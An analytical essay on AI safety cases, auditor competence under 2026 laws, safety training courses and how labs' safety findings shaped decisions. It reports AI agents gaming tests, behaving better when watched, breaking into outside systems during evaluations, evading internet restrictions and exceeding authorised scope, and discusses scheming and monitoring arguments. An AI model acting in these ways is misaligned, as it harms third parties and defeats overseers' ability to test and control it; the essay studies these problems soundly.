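Safety cases came from engineering. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. By 2025 Anthropic's policy called for "an affirmative case" about the risks from models with misaligned goals, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*,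 a comparison of company policies.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. In an invented example, a company wants its engineers to spend six months using the model that sometimes alters the tests on its code. The company claims that fewer than one coding job in 10,000 will put an altered test into its products unnoticed. Its evidence is that the model altered no tests in 3,000 trial jobs, and that human reviewers missed only one of 100 alterations the company planted.

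The argument is that an altered test gets through only if the model alters it and the reviewer then misses the change. The trials suggest that the model alters tests in at most 0.1 per cent of jobs and that reviewers miss at most 5 per cent of alterations. Multiplying the two gives at most one job in 20,000, which is well within the claim.

But the multiplication assumes that the model's own alterations are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If the model alters tests rarely but cleverly, reviewers might miss nearly all of its alterations, and the same evidence would be consistent with a rate as high as one job in 1,000, ten times what the company claimed. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety framework that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the two, which leaves a reader no stated assumption to challenge.

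### What 3,000 clean trials can show

The figure of 0.1 per cent comes from a standard calculation. Suppose each job has the same chance, p, of going wrong, and the jobs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 jobs is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

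For a large number n of trials with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise it to about 0.16 per cent.

This bound could still allow many failures in deployment, because customers may use a model millions of times. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, says that thinking about safety cases drew his attention to problems too rare to show up in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 jobs has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in 3,000 trials, but would appear about 100 times in a million jobs.

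Aviation's one-in-a-billion target is far stricter. To support it by testing alone, an engineer would need about three billion flight hours, or 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing could not establish that software was this reliable. AI developers could complete three billion hours in about four months by running a million copies of a model at once, but they face a greater difficulty because the calculation's assumptions do not hold for AI.

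A thousand variations on one coding task may all probe the same weakness, so they provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated tasks. The trials also have to resemble the work the model will do, and people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. Navaie points out that the range of possible inputs is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish overall safety. Navaie thinks structured evidence is still worth having, as it is in medicine, where clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient either. But a drug's chemistry stays the same after the trial, while developers keep retraining models and giving them new tools, so the results of the 3,000 trials strictly apply only to the version that was tested.

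Strategic behaviour is a bigger problem for the calculation, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, could pass three million trials as easily as 3,000.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, writes in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that researchers might reasonably put the chance that scheming isn't a problem at 80 per cent. It would be much harder for them to become very confident whenever scheming really wasn't a problem, because a harmless model and a dangerous one might look alike. Greenblatt thinks a case outsiders can audit is harder still, because the evidence might convince an expert who studied all of it for a long time and still not fit into a clear argument.

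Some researchers have tried to write an argument that would cover a deceptive model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that learns honesty by debating another system in front of a judge. The case makes four claims: the system has become good at debating, a good debater is mostly honest, the system will not become much less honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. Evaluators could test the first claim fairly directly. The second needs a theory of what debate training rewards, and the sketch would be compelling only if researchers solved several open problems. The sketch is therefore weakest in the general knowledge that, in Abbott's theory, a profession needs for inference.

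### Whether engineers already have the theory

Some safety engineers think much of this knowledge already exists outside AI safety. Dobbe (2025) argues this in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with software for decades, and particularly on Nancy Leveson's work. In her account, safety is a property of a whole system, including the operators, managers and procedures around a machine, so nobody can establish that software is safe by examining only the software.

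Dobbe accuses AI safety researchers of confusing safety with reliability. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help a malicious government persecute people, and an unreliable weather forecast is usually harmless in aviation, because crews get new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. On this view, training a model on human preferences may make it more reliable, but a developer can't infer from this that its use is safe.

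An alignment researcher would try to train the cheating model not to alter tests, while a system safety engineer might begin by asking why it has permission to alter them. Removing the permission would be easy and would not require knowing whether the model had misunderstood its instructions or meant to cheat.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York add that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. An aeroplane is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. The criticism is a little unfair to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which explicitly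 covers design and training. Feakins and colleagues do acknowledge some discussion of earlier stages, but object mainly that it is thin.

The usual reply is that AI lacks what makes these methods work elsewhere. Besides the missing base rates, Navaie mentions the lack of stable behaviour over time and well-defined kinds of failure. Long (2026), a doctoral student in the York research community, makes a related argument in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Engineers first define the boundary of the system they are responsible for, then specify the conditions in which it will operate (its operational design domain). Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems that theorists of agency already study.

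A self-driving car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight. A comparable domain is hard to specify for a model that people use for legal advice, programming and companionship. The boundary is also hard to define if an agent can write new programs and give instructions to other agents.

Engineers can often remove a hazard without knowing its probability, so missing failure data is a weaker objection to system safety than it first appears. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now thinks it should train frontier models with no live internet access. The company didn't need a failure rate to reach that view. But removing hazards this way has limits, because customers will want some models to use the internet.

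Dobbe and Long agree on a good deal. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, because engineers can't specify what such a system should do in every setting, and he suggests simpler models for many safety-critical uses. Long concludes that the missing science matters. They disagree largely over what a company should do in the meantime. Dobbe's advice is more practical than Long's if the company can choose not to use a general-purpose model, but it is much less helpful to a company whose whole business is selling one.

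### Which occupation would own the work

Abbott would call describing AI safety as a branch of system safety a reduction, because it would mean that AI safety researchers have spent years on a problem that belongs to another field. David Robinson, one supporter of this view, helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. After resigning in autumn 2026, he argued that AI companies should rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

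Safety engineers know how to find hazards, structure an argument and keep it current. They have no special knowledge of whether a model's clean record reflects honesty or concealment, and a safety case for an advanced model may depend on that. Safety engineers and AI safety researchers therefore need each other, and Feakins and colleagues ask for closer collaboration.

The terms of that collaboration affect jurisdiction, because whoever decides when an argument is good enough controls inference. If AI safety researchers kept that decision, safety engineers would have an advisory role. If the engineers made it, the researchers would still have diagnosis and treatment, but they might end up like hospital laboratory staff, who produce results for a doctor to interpret. Neither outcome would be a disaster for safety.

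### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Capabilities researchers are a third candidate. On 28 September 2026, shortly after pausing work on its most capable models, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models behave in ways that are hard to foresee. The proposal partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

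*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the arguments the documents must contain on alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, staff should check training data, repair tasks that reward cheating, and track whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Containment includes repeated attempts to break out of the model's isolated environment and records that nobody can alter afterwards. For monitoring, the training run should pause automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time.

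Someone from another team then writes a dissent report that critiques the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A board committee can see the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check them.

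People who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to think otherwise. The dissent report addresses this known weakness of safety cases. A related device, the "risk case", argues that a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of it and note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. But risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, whereas OpenAI's dissenter responds to a safety case.

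Senior leaders of the training run are directly accountable for the safety case. This gives them a reason to take it seriously, but it also means that people whose main job is to finish the run largely control the argument. Safety staff hold one of the vetoes, which gives them much more power than an advisory role would. Their knowledge would matter most in writing dissents and judging the replies.

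In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the list a large improvement on existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but he did not think that even then it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about the habit of listing risks, presumably because a list can't include dangers nobody has thought of. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes, since the proposed vetoes all belong to one level of management. He thought an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if safeguards stopped it.

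Outside review was slower to arrive. On 9 October OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with third-party safety assessors, in a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers*. By 18 November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. But outsiders can judge the reasoning about a particular model only if the company publishes its safety case.

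### A published case and its review

Google DeepMind researchers published a "scheming inability" safety case in 2025. They argue that a model can't do serious harm by scheming if it lacks the necessary abilities, such as acting without being noticed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of this safety case, which used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that requires reviewers to look for reasons why each step of an argument might fail.

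The reviewers found substantial new problems, which affected the scope of the case and its usefulness for making decisions. They said the structured method helped them find these problems, and they credited DeepMind with making the review possible by publishing the case. This is better evidence for the engineers' claim to the work than any general argument about aviation, because their method exposed weaknesses in reasoning that AI specialists had thought ready to publish. But the reviewers were judging a method they had chosen themselves, and they did not compare it with a review by AI safety researchers who used no special framework.

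An inability argument also doesn't last long, because even if it is sound for one model, it fails once a successor can do what the argument says it can't. The developer then has to argue from the model's aims or from the safeguards around it. Safety engineers can help with the safeguards, but an argument from the model's aims depends on unfinished interpretability and alignment research.

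## Whether the knowledge is taught and certified

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used a method that safety engineers had already written down, so they could apply it to an AI system they had not built. AI safety knowledge would be similarly transferable if newcomers could learn it from courses and then apply it to an unfamiliar model. Many courses now teach it. Legislators in America and officials in Europe have also begun to write rules about who may audit or test an advanced model, which must describe what a competent person knows.

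### What the courses contain

Four well-known courses give some idea of what the field teaches. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has eight chapters. The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French centre CeSIA, has nine. ARENA, a programme of about a month for people who want to become research engineers, has four parts in its core material. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught a university course on AI safety in autumn 2025. This is a small sample, and such courses change often.

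All four cover how neural networks learn, how developers train them to do what people want, and how researchers study their internals. Only Hendrycks gives whole chapters to safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems, in which companies that each act sensibly produce a result none of them wants. He has no separate chapter on interpretability, which fits his view that the search for mechanistic explanations is misguided. The Atlas has one, along with chapters on evaluation and on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. ARENA's students mostly write code. They build a small language model, study its internals, train agents by reinforcement learning and design evaluations. Barak's course also covered economic effects and military uses.

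General machine learning takes up one chapter in each of the textbooks but roughly half of ARENA. Its opening part on building neural networks and most of its part on reinforcement learning could appear in an ordinary machine learning course. Counting chapters is crude, but the result makes it harder to claim that AI safety is a separate occupation. ARENA is probably the hardest of the four for a newcomer, largely because of material that a capabilities researcher already knows. The textbooks contain more that is new to her, but she could read either in a few weeks.

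The courses do teach some theory. The Atlas's chapter on specification explains why a system trained to raise a score will tend to raise it by any means available. A student who understood this could predict, before anyone had seen it happen, that a coding model might alter its tests. Another chapter explains how a model can behave well throughout training and still have learned the wrong goal, because the right and wrong goals led to the same behaviour there. These principles apply to systems that don't exist yet, as Abbott's theory requires. They are much less help in predicting how often a model will cheat, or what else it will learn from cheating. For example, a student who had mastered all this material in 2024 would have had little reason to expect that training on insecure code would make a model praise Nazis.

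### Learning from a mentor

People who want to do research usually need more than a textbook. The best-known next step is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), in which early-career researchers spend about three months on a project under an experienced mentor. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and that admission is now nearly as competitive as at Harvard, which accepts around 4 per cent of applicants.

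Applications to the programme grew twentyfold in three years, nearly trebling each year, while Arb Research estimates that the whole field grows by about 20 per cent a year. The programme has therefore become selective mainly because so many people want to join. This selectivity makes its fellows likely to be very able, but it is not evidence of what they learn.

Doctors and chemists also learn from mentors, so mentorship alone doesn't make a field a craft. But junior doctors start hospital work after years of common instruction, and two from different medical schools can discuss a patient in the same terms. MATS fellows have less common instruction. One might spend three months on interpretability and another on AI control, and they could leave with different methods and assumptions about what is likely to go wrong.

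According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing (an older academic field that studies how computers handle language) complain that interpretability trainees don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. These academics are defending their own field, and someone who rediscovers a method has shown that she can do the work. But a student who learns mainly from one mentor tends to learn only what that mentor knows, and a common curriculum is the usual way to prevent this.

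Experienced researchers can evidently recognise competence, but they often do it through personal acquaintance. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on somebody he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. A professional job in alignment isn't enough to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective discussion site. Candidates have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on its sister site, LessWrong. This may work well enough among researchers, but it doesn't help a judge or a company executive choose an expert.

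Programmes often measure their success by how many graduates go on to work in AI safety. These figures are hard to interpret because applicants already want a safety career, and a programme that rejects more than nine in ten of them can choose those most likely to succeed without it. Suppose 80 of every 100 graduates work in the field a year later, but 65 would have found such work anyway. The programme then made the difference for only 15. A fairer measure would compare graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

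Even that comparison would not separate what fellows learned from whom they met. Transformer notes that a tight circle of donors associated with effective altruism funds much of the field's training, including MATS and ARENA, and similar donors support many of the non-profits where graduates might work. A high placement rate could show that employers value the training, which would be evidence of teachable knowledge, or only that they trust the people who chose the trainees.

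On this evidence, newcomers can learn the basic theory from a book but still learn how to do good research largely from particular people. Many young sciences work roughly this way, but it becomes a problem when outsiders need to tell who is competent, as several governments now do.

### What the law expects an auditor to know

Three American laws from 2026 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describe the competence of an auditor or evaluator.

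| Text | Competence required | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Staff who "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge, skills and abilities | The auditor at first; the state can investigate complaints |
| California SB 813 | Staff with "sufficient technical expertise" | A state agency, using criteria it must develop by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of using experts in frontier model safety | The developer at first; the attorney general enforces the law |
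| EU code of practice | Relevant technical expertise, academic or professional | The developer at first; the EU's AI Office can request records |

AB 1405 will make registration compulsory from 2029 for anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. The text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), doesn't require an examination. Auditors list any relevant certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words, and name the standards they use. They must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Audits must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

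SB 813 creates a more prestigious, voluntary status, that of independent verification organisation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, described these organisations as "effectively super-auditors". The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. Although it would seem very lax for a medical board to let candidates propose their own treatments, the state has no settled list of methods to impose, and it may learn something from comparing the proposals.

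Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duty starts in 2028 for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". Of the American laws, this one comes closest to naming AI safety as a body of knowledge that an auditor needs.

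The European code is more specific about good work. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes its requirement for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". According to the code's glossary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a rigorous evaluation should have internal validity, meaning its results are accurate in the test setting, and external validity, meaning they are a reasonable guide to behaviour elsewhere. Other researchers should also be able to reproduce it. The glossary's examples include using adequate sample sizes, controlling for confounding variables and keeping test questions out of the training data.

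A statistician or an experimental psychologist would recognise most of that list. A few items are more specific to AI, such as reading a model's reasoning traces and reducing its ability to evade oversight. The glossary therefore supports the view that evaluators rely mainly on general measurement skills and less on specialist knowledge of how a model might defeat a test. It also defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as best. In Abbott's terms, that leaves developers, not evaluators, with the authority to define good practice.

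### Accountants and safety researchers

The American laws also affect which occupation will do the auditing. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and competence by following their profession's own standards, which include a duty of professional competence. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. AI safety researchers have no equivalent professional body, so they must satisfy the state's rules directly.

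The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants call their own auditing rules "generally accepted auditing standards", and AI safety has no comparable set. Because the Act allows auditors to hire expertise under contract, an accounting firm could qualify by engaging a few safety researchers, while its own lead auditor signed the report. Abbott would call this subordination, because the researchers' knowledge would be essential but another occupation would control the conclusion.

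In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins warns clients that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from AI companies. It suggests that companies also consider firms from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity auditing, which could learn about frontier models before 2028. This treats AI safety as a subject that competent outsiders could learn in 18 months.

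Giving accountants a large part in this work makes some sense, because these audits are mainly about compliance. The Illinois auditor must determine whether a company followed its own published safety framework and met the law's other requirements. Suppose a company promises to check whether its coding model alters the tests used to evaluate its code, and then reports 3,000 clean trials. An accountant can check that the trials took place and that nobody deleted the failures. She probably can't tell whether the model recognised that it was being tested, which affects how much the clean record shows. An audit by accountants alone could correctly find that the company had kept its promise but miss the danger the promise was meant to address.

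### Recognising knowledge or creating demand for it

The wording of these texts suggests that legislators are mostly creating demand for a body of knowledge that they hope will exist by the time the rules apply. California requires auditors to follow standards only if such standards exist. The European code exempts companies that can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), so its drafters evidently thought that such a search might fail. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay until 2028 gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to develop the auditing expertise that Illinois will need.

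SB 813 changed in the same direction during its passage through the legislature. The original bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had private bodies certify the safety of models, and in some lawsuits courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later version would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. The final law mainly provides for choosing assessors. An audit may count as evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. Trade associations opposed the bill, so uncertainty about the science may not explain all of these changes. They still spared the state from having to decide what a safe model looks like.

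The laws give AI safety a little recognition. SB 813 requires working groups on standards to include "AI safety experts" alongside engineers from competing AI companies, so the legislature regarded them as separate groups. But the law doesn't define an AI safety expert or give the experts more say than the engineers.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that registering AI auditors was premature. Its representative told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. A supporter of the bill testified that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could provide similar confidence in AI. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, so it has a motive to prefer delay. But its description of the field roughly matches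 the evidence on benchmarks, and the supporter's comparison holds only if AI auditing has standards like those that accountants took decades to develop.

### The precedent of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity faced a similar question earlier. In 2013 the US National Research Council concluded in *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* that the work was too varied to treat as a single occupation. It advised the government and others to professionalise a cybersecurity occupation only if its characteristics were well defined and stable, its workforce had deficiencies that professionalisation could help correct, and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. It warned that certificates could go out of date as technology changed, and that requirements could shut out talented people with unusual backgrounds.

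Cybersecurity has since developed largely in this piecemeal way. America has no general licence for the work. In 2017 its National Institute of Standards and Technology published a framework that divides the field into work roles, and the Defense Department now sets qualifications by role. Britain has gone further. Its UK Cyber Security Council, a chartered body, awards professional titles in particular specialisms. Nobody can say how an early universal licence would have turned out, but even without one, security specialists gained considerable influence in companies, probably because break-ins were frequent and expensive.

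AI safety as a whole fails the Council's test of stability. An examination written in 2024 might well have tested candidates on sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind's team turned against within about a year. Some roles would do better, because neither the statistics of a clean test record nor the skills needed to check a company's records will change much with the next model. Judging whether a model is hiding something is much less settled, although that skill would most distinguish a safety researcher from an accountant.

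Waiting for settled knowledge also has drawbacks. Companies will go on training more capable models in the meantime, and without outside auditors the public has to rely on what the companies choose to disclose. Signing audits might push researchers to agree on methods, as outside duties may have done for economists. Auditors who visit several companies could compare failures across them, which no single company's staff could do.

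*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, tries to deal with the uncertainty by grading audits. Its four levels of assurance range from audits of limited duration to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if somebody tries to deceive the auditor. A company could start with a modest audit and claim only as much confidence as that audit supports. AB 1405 provides a more basic protection by requiring auditors to report what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access or evidence. Neither measure prevents an executive from treating a low-level audit as proof of safety, much as banks came to rely on risk models that everybody used.

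Requiring audits now is easier to defend than certifying individual auditors, because an audit can be useful while its methods are still changing. But the quality of auditors still matters a great deal, because a bad one could be hard to spot. In cybersecurity, attackers test the work constantly, so a poor specialist may be found out within months. Catastrophic AI failures should be much rarer, so an incompetent auditor could approve models for years without an obvious mistake.

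Anthropic's experiment with a planted fault suggests one way to examine candidates without waiting for a disaster. Examiners could give each candidate a model with a hidden problem, see who found it, and change the problem whenever the technology changed. Capabilities researchers and accountants could take the same test, which would show whether safety researchers were better at the work. The test could only cover faults that somebody already knows how to plant.

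## What company decisions show about safety researchers' authority

An auditor who found a planted fault would still need somebody at the company to act on it. Executives decide whether to train or release a model, so the clearest sign of safety researchers' authority would be a costly decision that executives would not have made without a safety finding. Outsiders can rarely identify such a decision, because companies seldom publish their internal arguments and an executive may reach the same decision for another reason, such as a scandal in the news.

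### The break-up of Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024. The company broke up the team and moved its members to other groups.

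Leike gave his reasons in posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not think the company was on course to deal with the problems its next models would bring. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power.

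Leike was judging future systems and had no test result to show executives. The leaders who allocated the computers did not act on his judgement, and ignoring it had few immediate consequences for them beyond the loss of two senior researchers. Company politics may also explain the outcome. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman was back within days, so the team had lost its most powerful sponsor for reasons that had little to do with its research.

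OpenAI continued its safety work. Arb Research lists several safety teams there in 2025, including Alignment, Safety Systems and Preparedness, but no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda.

### A promise to pause, and some pauses

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

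This decision rested on a view of competition, and it took a useful rule away from safety researchers. Under the old policy, a researcher who showed that the safeguards were inadequate could point out that the company had already agreed to stop. The new policy would also require her to win an argument about how far behind competitors were, on which she has no special expertise. Anthropic could fairly reply that a company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful rival. The new policy also relies on regular risk reports, which outsiders can criticise.

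Within six months both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

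OpenAI's next pause, in late September, was much broader. It stopped most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that had got round internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

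All of these pauses followed incidents, and the August ones were fairly short. But executives can't learn from news of a break-in which training to stop or when to restart it. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That diagnosis is a reason to examine what the training rewards, and it resembles what safety courses already taught about systems that pursue a high score. Safety researchers helped the executives understand what had gone wrong, although it was the incident that gave them a reason to act.

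Anthropic paused some training in August, only six months after dropping its pledge, which also suggests that written promises matter less than one might think. But the pause covered only selected training environments. The pledge had covered development as a whole, and nobody yet knows whether the company would pause all of it.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety expertise can influence what a company does. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The testers found the problem before the public used the model, and OpenAI gave up a launch in a month when its competitors also had new models to promote. But it had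 begun selling GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, so it still had a recent model to offer.

An executive could have made the same decision without caring much about safety research. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and business customers would be wary of giving it access to their systems. A capabilities researcher might also have wanted to delay the release, treating the behavior as an ordinary product fault. The company had already spent the summer explaining what its agents had done, and another incident in October would have been far more embarrassing than a late release.

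Legal exposure is harder to assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an industry-wide investigation by America's Federal Trade Commission, which an official confirmed on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks, so lawyers may have urged caution before either September decision. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That was too late to have caused either decision, though OpenAI's lawyers could have expected such a suit.

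The order of events suggests that public incidents were the main reason the companies acted when they did. OpenAI's best-known safety researchers made a serious case in 2024, when there had been no incident, and lost. The company stopped training in 2026, after it had had incidents. But models also became more dangerous and tests improved over those two years, which could help explain the difference. Safety findings probably had more influence on what the companies did than on when they acted. The test results for GPT-6.1 Astra very likely mattered, but it is much less clear that they would have been enough without the incidents.

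### Numbers of staff and rules on publishing

Safety researchers might have little authority because there are so few of them, but estimates of their number vary widely. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from a film, *The AI Doc*, that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things a person can) and fewer than 200, or about 1 per cent, focus on safety. Arb Research puts the number working on iterative alignment alone at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense", mostly in the teams that finish training a model before release.

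The two figures are so far apart because those teams also make the product pleasant to use. Developers absorbed preference training into ordinary product work, so a company can count the same engineer as safety or product staff, whichever is more convenient. A figure for the share of a company's staff who work on safety therefore means little without a definition of safety work. Even a good figure would be weak evidence of authority, since a large safety staff may have less influence than one person with a veto.

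We learn more from what safety staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that publication review was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. He said the review affected which projects people chose, because nobody wants to spend months on work that the company may not release. A former researcher there told Transformer that the bar for claims about how good AI would be was "much, much lower" than for talking about its downsides.

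These accounts are anonymous, come from one company and may come from one person. OpenAI has published some alarming research, including work on how narrow training can make a model broadly malicious. A higher bar for frightening claims could be defended, since a false alarm about a dangerous model might do real damage, but the defence would be stronger if the reviewers had mainly asked for better evidence. If the accounts are right, outsiders see a biased sample of what safety researchers know, and executives may hear fewer warnings than their own staff could give.

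### Which claims get a hearing

Engineers' habits also affect whose concerns are taken seriously. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) reports 75 interviews from 2021 to 2023 with people who build or study AI, most of them in companies. Widder was studying AI ethics, which includes bias and privacy, but many of the workplaces were the kind where safety researchers also work.

Interviewees often regarded ethics work as a chore. It came as paperwork before a release, including "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and where it performs badly. One engineer had once worked out how to complete the release steps, so her team left them to her from then on. Another engineer disliked model cards because two people might fill them in differently. His team was writing software to generate the answers from the data, and he wasn't sure the process needed a person.

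Widder concludes that ethics work gained some legitimacy when people quantified or automated it, while claims based on personal experience usually failed. In the most detailed example, a woman of colour was developing virtual reality software that showed users a pair of white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that worked with one hand. She first cited research suggesting that inclusive products keep their users, then described her own experience of seeing the wrong hands. Her team told her that nobody had asked for such features, and made the hands grey.

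This example fits only half of the conclusion, because the research and the business argument failed too. The study also describes cases without measuring how often each kind of claim succeeded. Numbers brought only limited legitimacy, since engineers who accepted model cards as normal practice still found them tedious. Widder also notes that Google fired Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. She had helped create model cards and a well-known measurement of bias in facial recognition, but this earlier quantitative work did not protect her when she raised a concern the company disliked.

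Safety researchers who present numbers will probably get into the discussion but may not win it. Leike's judgement about unpreparedness was easy to dismiss as one man's opinion. A test result is harder to dismiss, but a company that accepts only test results will tend to ignore dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure. Widder suggests "humble technical practices", in which researchers present figures and state clearly what the figures can't show. That is good scientific practice, although an executive who wants to go ahead may use the stated limits as an excuse.

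### Outside evaluators inside the companies

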